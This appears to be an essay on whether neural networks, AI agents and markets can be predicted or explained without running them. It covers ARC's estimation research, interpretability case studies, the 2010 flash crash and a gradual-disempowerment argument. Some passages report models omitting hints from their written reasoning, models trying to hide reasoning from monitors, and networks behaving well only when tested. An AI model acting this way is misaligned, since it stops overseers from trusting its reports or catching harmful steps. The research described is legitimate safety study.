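The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the aim with a program that flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only runs the network needs about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million samples, or 3 million in all. (A reliable estimate would take several times as many in both cases.)

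The calculation saves computation only if we know that the three conditions are independent. If the same rare input triggered all three, the chance of them occurring together would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent.

The center conjectures that structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The *matching sampling principle* holds that for every network architecture there is an estimator with these properties:

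1. For any setting of the weights, it can use some explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the network's own.
2. Given about as much computing time as N runs, its squared error is no larger than that of N random samples.
3. It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives the estimate from the structure of the network.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could be the correct average itself, which the estimator would then repeat. In the corrected version, the input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator receives a random c and has to estimate the average over all x. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for the explanation to list.

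The third condition has no formal definition. Suppose a simple argument from a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred ones, giving an average of 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. Its estimate would rise to 1 only if it were given a reason why the other inputs behave the same way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, states the rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule is meant to protect against a network that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

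A short explanation can correct an estimate of a formula's behavior without running the formula. Take three random bits and the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)". Treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 that the formula is true. The correct probability is 1/8, because b appears in both brackets.

Matching sampling is not yet a shortcut, because the estimator may take as long as the sampling would. The center hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will easily beat it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The principle is also compatible with irreducibility, because if the output depends only on c, there is nothing to average and the estimator has enough time to run the network.

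### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple layered network with random weights when its inputs are normally distributed.

Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling takes some 85,000 random inputs.

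Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer's activity by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known.
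2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the layer before.
3. At each simple function, such as the one that removes negative numbers, approximate the function by a polynomial and calculate the new cumulants, dropping those above a chosen order K.
4. After the last layer, read off the averages.

This works well in wide random networks because each sum has many small, nearly unrelated parts, so its distribution is close to normal. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, Wu and colleagues prove that the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers and ignores constant factors. It holds on average over the random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for any particular network.

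The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tests its method on networks with 256 neurons per layer and the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. It compares the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. In networks with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed around 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling, and with 4 hidden layers they needed 10 to 100 times less. With 8 hidden layers, the most detailed version (K = 4) did worse than sampling. According to the paper, the method often takes longer to run than sampling even when it needs less arithmetic, because nobody has optimized the code.

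In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimators, with $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that the center's methods break down as networks get deeper. Networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. One participant's survey of the methods, *A technique census of Phase 1*, describes carrying distributions through the layers as "closed as a competitor" on these networks. Another entrant's *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that an analytic estimator lost to plain sampling, and that a more careful sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic one.

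AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the second phase, which uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and has a submission deadline of October 17, 2026. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of the analytic methods depends on the ratio of depth to width. If they are right, these methods should do better in the second phase, because the ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in their successful tests with 4 layers of 256 neurons.

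### Rare events

Sampling works worst for rare events. An event that happens once in half a million runs will probably not appear in 5,695 samples, so its estimated probability will be zero. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that this estimate has a tiny squared error, so a fair test has to measure the error relative to the probability itself.

Without running the network, Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that an output exceeds a threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples would take, they kept the relative error under 30 percent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. Their method continued to outperform the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

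For trained language models, by contrast, the methods that did best in one set of tests still ran the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes these tests, in which each method estimated the probability of a particular next token in transformers with one, two and four layers. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best methods were forms of *importance sampling*, which picks inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for that choice. Methods that fitted a distribution to the network's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

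Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, which sometimes nobody knows how to do. The center's example is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any file into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input gives that output. If the function behaves like a random one, the probability is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

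### Averages without single outputs

A shortcut can therefore exist for calculating average behavior even when none exists for individual outputs. Rule 30 is another example, because if the starting row is random, every later cell is black with probability one half. Wu and colleagues make the broader conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, and they list the average behavior of cellular automata among the problems for testing it.

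An explanation that lets an algorithm predict a network's behavior without running it need not help a person understand the network. The Alignment Research Center expects that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use them, and people would see only its estimates. Paul Christiano, the center's executive director, gave the example of a chess program in the comments on his post *Returning to ARC* (2026). A good explanation of the program should predict, with less computation than playing the games would take, how often it beats a given opponent. The predicted win rate should fall in positions where the program isn't trying to win, but the explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

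By Woodward's standard, such an explanation has the same weakness as the oracle that answers what-if questions one at a time. The length theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang don't rule it out, because they limit explanations that people can read.

### Trained networks and the case against the program

Nobody has yet extended the result on random networks to trained ones. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and the method drops those. The Alignment Research Center plans to run a second process alongside training to record which of them to keep, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the center's methods roughly match sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas, but fall further behind on a matrix quantity called the permanent.

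Even some tiny trained networks have not been fully explained. The center has published a set of them, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge. *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one 4o4-ai more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining the whole set would be a huge milestone. A commenter on his post claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of these networks from their weights, but the code is private, so others can't readily check the claim.

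Cryptography raises a more basic objection. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. A network's weights could in principle hide its workings in the same way, so no method that starts from the finished weights could succeed in every case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts this point, which is the main reason for watching the network train. The observer would then have the same kind of advantage as the maker of a time-lock puzzle, who knows a shortcut to the solution. The essay also concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure.

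Christiano separates two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. But people chose which regularities to study, and a network's behavior might include many that nobody would have singled out. The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he rates at "less than 50-50". He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

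## The case that learned and engineered systems are mostly reducible

Premise 3, that large neural networks have no shortcut, treats them like rule 30. But engineers designed the software, and training selected the weights because they do something useful. Systems that people design or train to be useful may be much more orderly than a typical complicated system.

### Modules

Engineers divide a system into parts with few connections, partly to make its faults easier to find. Suppose a program has 30 on-off settings that may all affect one another. Testing every combination takes 2³⁰ runs, or about a billion. If the designer splits it into three modules that don't interact, with ten settings each, 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 runs are enough.

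This argument applies to a neural network's architecture, which usually repeats one kind of layer dozens of times, but not to its weights. Nobody debugs weights one at a time, so there is no similar reason for training to separate different functions into different parts of the network.

Modules don't guarantee a shortcut either. SHA-256 is fully public and applies a simple round of operations 64 times, yet there is no known shortcut for applying the whole function a billion times in a row, with each result as the next input.

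### Learning needs regularity

There are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures with a million gray pixels, each in one of 256 shades. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a table with that many entries. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights do this kind of task well.

"Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?" attributes the success of small neural networks partly to physics. Real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and the processes that produce them have regularities that a small network can exploit. For example, distant parts often don't affect each other directly, and an object stays the same when it moves. Many physical laws are also short polynomials, and four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

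In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. One of his examples was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein chain could in principle fold in an astronomical number of ways, but real proteins fold quickly and reliably, so there is structure to learn. The conjecture is hard to test because "pattern" comes close to meaning "something that can be modeled efficiently".

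An experiment in Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* fits this view. He trained a network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's runs, then had it continue new runs. It usually got the simple stretches right but the complicated ones only roughly right, and its errors then compounded.

But these arguments are about the task, not the network trained on it. If there is a compact solution for telling cats from dogs, a trained network may already be that solution, and there may be no faster way to get the network's output than to run it. Similarly, the cosine formula is a shortcut for predicting a pendulum's motion, but nobody expects a further shortcut for evaluating the formula.

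### A built-in preference for simple functions

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) accepts that people care about only a tiny share of all functions, but raises the question of how networks find them. One answer is that networks are biased toward simple functions even before training.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on yes-or-no functions of seven bits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest.

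To measure the networks' bias toward simple functions, the researchers gave them random weights 100 million times and recorded which function resulted each time. Functions whose lists of outputs compress well came up far more often. Roughly, each extra bit of complexity halved a function's probability. Each extra bit also doubles the number of functions, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function picked at random from all possible functions is almost always complex.

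They then weakened the preference by drawing the weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average one, but this was too little to offset the number of complex functions. These networks did much worse than the original ones on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex targets. Changing the preference and seeing performance change is better evidence that the preference affects performance than observing that trained networks are simple.

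Philosophical critics question the word "simple". *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every predictor favors simplicity in some description language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) says its authors know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of individual models to success on new data. The choice of language also matters for a list as short as 128 bits. These objections weaken the explanation of why a preference for simplicity helps, but they do not undermine the measured difference between the two kinds of network.

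*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) links the preference for simple functions to *weight decay*, a common training method that pulls weights toward zero. The proof covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store weights at a fixed precision. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute it grows in proportion to K / log K. Ideal training with weight decay would therefore find something close to the shortest program, though real training may never reach that ideal.

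Even if training did favor short programs, those programs would not have to be fast, as rule 30 shows. The simplicity argument therefore supports the hope that networks have short descriptions, but gives little evidence about whether they have computational shortcuts.

### The network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The training set was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model quickly memorized those pairs but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent.

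They found that the trained network works like this:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs by the school formulas, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for all five values of k and adds up the results, weighted by fixed amounts. The highest total wins.

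For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score of 1. With all five values of k weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's 1.4 million output scores with the formula in step 3, which used five fitted weights, compared with more than 200,000 weights in the network. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

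They described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that nobody had explained how the neurons carry out their part of step 2. Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a related network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron in that network supplies the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly the integral that gives the required cosine. This let them put an upper limit on the neurons' error without trying every input. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained how such networks arise in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. The neurons' individual errors then cancel in something like a majority vote.

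An explanation can also describe a cleaner algorithm than the one a network runs. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), idealized models built from patterns in trained networks' weights reached 95.8 percent accuracy, while the networks reached only 0.40 percent. The patterns show that an algorithm is partly present in the weights, but the idealized models don't describe the networks' behavior faithfully, because they correctly answer problems that the networks get wrong.

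Multiplication modulo 113 looked much messier, because earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it use every frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) first relabeled each number with an exponent of 3. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17.

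After the relabeling, only 4 frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to one frequency each, up from none before it. The same mechanism appeared in about 80 percent of training runs with different seeds. A network can therefore look patternless only because people describe it in the wrong terms. But mathematicians had known the right terms for multiplication for centuries, and nobody has a comparable relabeling for everything a language model does.

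### Smaller copies of large models

Engineers often shrink networks to save money, and their success shows how much of a network is dispensable. *Pruning* deletes weights. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted half the weights of a 175-billion-weight language model, without retraining it and with little loss of accuracy. *Quantization* stores each weight more coarsely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion weights, most of them stored in about four bits each instead of the usual 16. Musat mentions language models trained successfully with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1.

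*Distillation* trains a smaller network on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took existing open models and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its reasoning model R1. This is how they scored on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students:

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Score |
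|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

R1 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the 32-billion-weight copy takes nearly as much computing per token as R1 does. The copy is a much shorter description than R1 but hardly a shortcut. The 14-billion-weight copy needs less than half the computing and loses about ten points.

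*Speculative decoding* measures more directly how predictable a large model is. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the proposals before the first one that fails, then adds a token from the large model. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly.

In 2022 Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google tried this on a translation model with 11 billion weights, using a small model with 77 million, about 140 times fewer. When the large model always chose its most probable token, it accepted about 75 percent of the small model's proposals. With seven proposals at a time, that rate gives an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... + 0.75⁷, or 3.6 tokens per pass of the large model. They measured a speedup of 3.4 times. EAGLE-3, a 2025 method whose small model also reads the large model's internal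 activity, reported speedups of up to 6.5 times.

A small model can therefore predict most of a large model's next tokens with little compute, but not the full text. If each proposed token is accepted independently with probability 0.75, the chance that the small model alone gets 100 tokens in a row right is about 3 in 10 trillion. Speculative decoding also reduces waiting time but not the amount of arithmetic, since the large model still has to process every token.

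The failures may be important even if they are few. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept nearly the same average accuracy but did much worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual. A hospital that replaced a diagnostic network with a smaller copy could lose accuracy on the rare diseases for which doctors most need help.

A good small copy of a model is also no easier to interpret. Nobody can look at 77 million weights and say why the model produced a particular sentence. The copy reduces computing time, and perhaps description length, but a person must study it further to get an explanation from it.

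### Wolfram's case for irreducible learning

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that training picks out pieces of complicated computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building orderly mechanisms. If so, people who insist on understandable systems would have to give up the power of irreducible processes.

Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models. In a *rule array*, each cell at each step follows one of two cellular automaton rules, and "training" means choosing which. He wanted a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. To find one, he changed one choice at a time at random and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse. This succeeded easily, usually with arrangements that look haphazard and differ from one attempt to the next. A person can get the same result by putting a single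 cell of the second rule in the right place, but the random procedure normally misses this solution.

These experiments show that a search can succeed without finding anything a person would call a mechanism, but they don't show that understandable systems are less capable. Wolfram also built rule arrays by hand to compute the eight-entry tables of rules 30 and 110. They are easy to follow and compute the same tables as the arrays his search found, but they are considerably larger.

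These models are also hard to call irreducible, because irreducibility concerns how the work grows with the number of steps, and a rule array of fixed size has a fixed number of steps. Similarly, a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token. That computation is already short, even if there is no faster way to get the token.

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where people can find regularities. He doubts that these will match what people want to know about a network. The addition network is a counterexample, but it is tiny and was trained on a task with a known algebraic structure. He also thinks machine learning usually can't follow an irreducible computation through all its steps. In theory, a model that writes out its steps can do this.

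### Models that reason in writing

A transformer with 60 layers can do only a limited number of sequential operations before it produces a token. Suppose it has to solve a time-lock puzzle with a thousand squarings, without knowing the two prime factors of the modulus. As far as anyone knows, the squarings then have to happen in order, so a long enough chain won't fit into one pass. If the model writes down each result, the next pass can start from there. Musat cites several proofs that a transformer that can write intermediate tokens is *Turing complete*, meaning that with unlimited room it can carry out any computation. This holds even if its weights have fixed precision.

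Such a model could, for example, run rule 110 by writing one row after another. A fast way to predict the model's final answer for every starting row would then also be a fast way to predict rule 110, and most computer scientists think no such method exists, even with many processors. Understanding the weights would not get around this, because the difficulty lies in predicting rule 110 itself. This is the strongest support for premise 3.

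The argument that models need written steps applies only to serial tasks. A model may add up a column of figures in writing, but a calculator gives the same answer without the model's text. The proofs show what written steps make possible, but not how much of the text that models write is necessary. Nobody knows what share of everyday requests needs long serial work.

Long agent runs are also harder to predict because errors add up. A predictor that is right about 99 percent of an agent's steps will get all of a thousand steps right only about once in 23,000 runs, if its errors are independent. A developer who needs to know exactly what an agent will do generally has to run a copy in a test environment, along with copies of the web pages and agents it deals with. Broad questions, such as how often agents finish a certain kind of task, are easier because past runs provide evidence. A monitor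 can work without predicting anything, since it only has to recognize a harmful step before the software carries it out.

The written steps can also help explain the result. Computing a thousand successive squarings takes a thousand steps in order, but a thousand people with the list can check one squaring each at the same time. Speculative decoding depends on the same difference between producing a sequence and checking it. A reader can also find the step where a mistake occurred, or change one step and have the model continue from there.

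A model's written reasoning explains its answer only if it reflects how the model reached that answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. But using a hint doesn't require a long calculation, so the models could do it without writing anything down. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models a side task hard enough to require written steps, and found that the models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Written reasoning is therefore most likely to be a real explanation when the answer depends on it. Even then, further training could turn the text into a shorthand that people can't read.

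### Four different answers to premise 3

Whether a large neural network has a shortcut depends on which part of it the question concerns.

- *The architecture* is the easiest case. People designed it and can describe it in a few pages. From that description they can calculate, without running the network, how much computing each token takes.
- *The learned mechanism* is an open question for large models. The arithmetic networks show that training can find a compact mechanism, and regular data make one likely for common skills. Stored facts and rare cases may still make a full description very long.
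- *Typical outputs* are largely reducible. Much smaller models predict most tokens of ordinary text, and other estimates of average behavior don't require an exact prediction of any single text.
- *Individual outputs* usually have no known shortcut if the exact text matters. For a short answer this is a minor inconvenience, since running the model is cheap. For a long calculation on a serial problem, there is probably no shortcut even to the final answer.

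## Whether AI-run economies can be explained

Premise 3 also covers economies run by AI systems. People usually have to run a large neural network to learn its exact output, and in an economy of such networks, each one would also react to the others. But long before AI systems traded in markets, economists disagreed about how far anyone can explain a market.

### Patterns and prices

Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) that economists can explain the principle on which a market works and predict the pattern of its behavior, but cannot predict particular prices. For instance, an economist can predict that capping rents far below the market level will cause a shortage of apartments, without knowing what any apartment would have rented for.

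Hayek attributed this limit to missing data. Vilfredo Pareto had calculated that finding the prices and quantities in a market with 100 people and 700 goods means solving 70,699 equations. Even someone who could solve them all would first have to learn what each person wanted. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts.

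Irreducibility is a different limit because it applies even to someone who has all the facts. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall adds that Hayek's view implies a problem in economists' theoretical models, separate from the shortage of data.

### Computing an equilibrium

A market is in *equilibrium* when people want to buy exactly as much of every good as others want to sell at current prices. In the traditional picture, which goes back to Léon Walras, an imaginary auctioneer announces prices, hears how much everyone would buy and sell, and adjusts the prices until the amounts match.

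Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, called this picture implausible because the known methods for computing equilibrium prices can take far too long. Later proofs support him. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for some markets with fairly simple preferences. This means it is among the hardest of a group of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding an equilibrium is easy in other markets, such as those in which each person's satisfaction rises in proportion to the amount of each good.

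Axtell's alternative is a market in which small groups trade whenever it benefits them, with no auctioneer. Suppose Ann has 10 apples, Ben has 10 loaves, and each wants as even a mix of apples and loaves as possible. An auctioneer would set the exchange rate at one apple per loaf, and both would end up with 5 of each. If they bargain instead, Ann might first get 4 loaves for 2 apples, then swap 2 more apples for 2 loaves. She ends up with 6 apples and 6 loaves, and Ben with 4 of each. No further swap can help one of them without hurting the other, so trading stops.

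The two trades took place at different prices, and another order of bargaining would have left Ann and Ben with different amounts. Axtell concludes that decentralized trade always reaches a stable result, but that the result depends on the sequence of trades. Finding out who ends up with what therefore requires knowing that sequence. But one can predict without following the trades that they will stop once no swap helps both sides. Similarly, a coarser description of a system can stay predictable when the details don't.

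Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell's trading groups need a great deal of information about their members. Unlike Axtell, Stodder finds in *Complexity Measures and Macroeconomic Stability of Centralized and Decentralized Exchange* that centralized exchange has a far lower worst-case complexity than decentralized trade with money. In *The Complexity of Coordination*, however, simulated agents reached an equilibrium within a reasonable time by interacting on a network, although the general problem is hard.

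These results concern how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium, and they do not show that markets are irreducible. A market is itself a kind of computation, so if no feasible computation can find a certain equilibrium, traders are unlikely to find it either. Predicting what traders will do is therefore a separate problem from finding the equilibrium.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American stocks fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010):

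1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software can trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, and the fund's software responded by selling more, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.
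3. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.
4. Buyers also disappeared for many individual stocks and funds. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's software kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to push prices down, and the crash also required a shortage of buyers.

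At least three academic papers are titled *The Flash Crash*, and they emphasize different things. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on both sides. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The middlemen, who buy to resell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total. On this account, prices had to fall until someone else was willing to buy. High-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others, but did not cause it.

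Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence that the 2010 Flash Crash spread because traders stopped keeping prices in line between markets. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged across trading venues were the first to crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) were the first to analyze the whole order book, including offers to buy or sell that nobody accepted, millisecond by millisecond. They blamed the crash on market conditions combined with a large sale that a fund had carried out in an unusually disruptive way.

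Prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted using a program that showed large sell orders and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled. He turned it on about 14 times on the day of the crash, and while it ran, its orders averaged more than 20 percent of the sell side. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6.

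Sarao did not admit to causing the 2010 Flash Crash. Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

### What the records left out

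These accounts answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The official report mainly reconstructs the sequence of events. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a typical pattern, in which prices drop sharply when sudden selling exceeds what middlemen are willing to hold. The prosecution had to show that Sarao misled other traders, which he could have done on a day without a crash. The remaining dispute is over whether the crash would have happened without the fund's sale, or without the spoofing.

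The fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, close to the gap of 33,944. Without the fund, the gap would have almost disappeared if everyone else had traded as they did. But some of them were buying or selling because the price was falling, so they might have traded differently. Counting contracts can't measure the effect of Sarao's spoof orders, because almost none were meant to be filled and they could affect the price only through other traders' reactions.

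Replaying the day would take little computation. The exchange's software matches the best prices first and, among equal prices, the earliest orders. Anyone with a full record of the orders could apply the same rule and reproduce the prices. If the fund's orders were deleted from that record, the replay would still include the orders that other traders sent in response to the actual fall. Nobody has a complete account of the programs and intentions behind those orders.

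People know the rule in rule 30 but have no quick way to find a distant row. Investigators of the crash had a record of what happened but lacked much of the rule that produced it, so missing information was their main obstacle, whether or not the market was also irreducible.

Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) tested whether limits on price movements would have made a difference to the crash by running nine simulations that reconstructed its critical elements. This addresses the what-if question directly, but the answer is reliable only to the extent that the simulated traders resemble the real ones.

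The speed of the crash was also an obstacle, mainly for people who might have intervened. No one could have followed the order book as it changed, but researchers could study it for years afterward. A simple automatic rule triggered the five-second pause without anyone having to understand the cause.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A public forecast can alter the outcome it predicts. Suppose the price of wheat next year will be 9 − F/2 dollars, where F is the price that a trusted forecaster announces. Farmers plant more when the forecast is high, which lowers the price. A forecast of $8 leads to a price of $5, and a forecast of $4 leads to $7, so both are wrong. But a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $6, so it is correct.

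In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a self-confirming forecast, one that stays correct after people react to it, exists under fairly general conditions. The price has to stay within a fixed range, and people's reactions have to change without jumps as the forecast changes. To find this forecast, a forecaster has to know how people will react, which brings back Hayek's problem of missing data. When there are many prices, finding it may also be hard for the same reason that finding an equilibrium is.

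Without smooth reactions, there may be no correct public forecast. Suppose all the farmers plant a second field if the forecast is $5 or more, which lowers the price from $7 to $4. Any forecast below $5 then leads to a price of $7, and any other forecast leads to $4. Thousands of farmers with different costs probably wouldn't react so abruptly, but thousands of copies of one AI model might.

### Economies that no longer need people

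*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. It argues that the economy serves people largely because it needs them as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and wages have stayed near 60 percent of output for over a century. If AI systems become better and cheaper workers, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose out to those that don't. Wages and household spending will then shrink as a share of the economy, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

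Kulveit and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, financial markets might move too fast for people to take part, and the economy might become too complex for anyone to understand or regulate. People would then resemble cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

This argument infers what could happen from incentives and includes no measurement of how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

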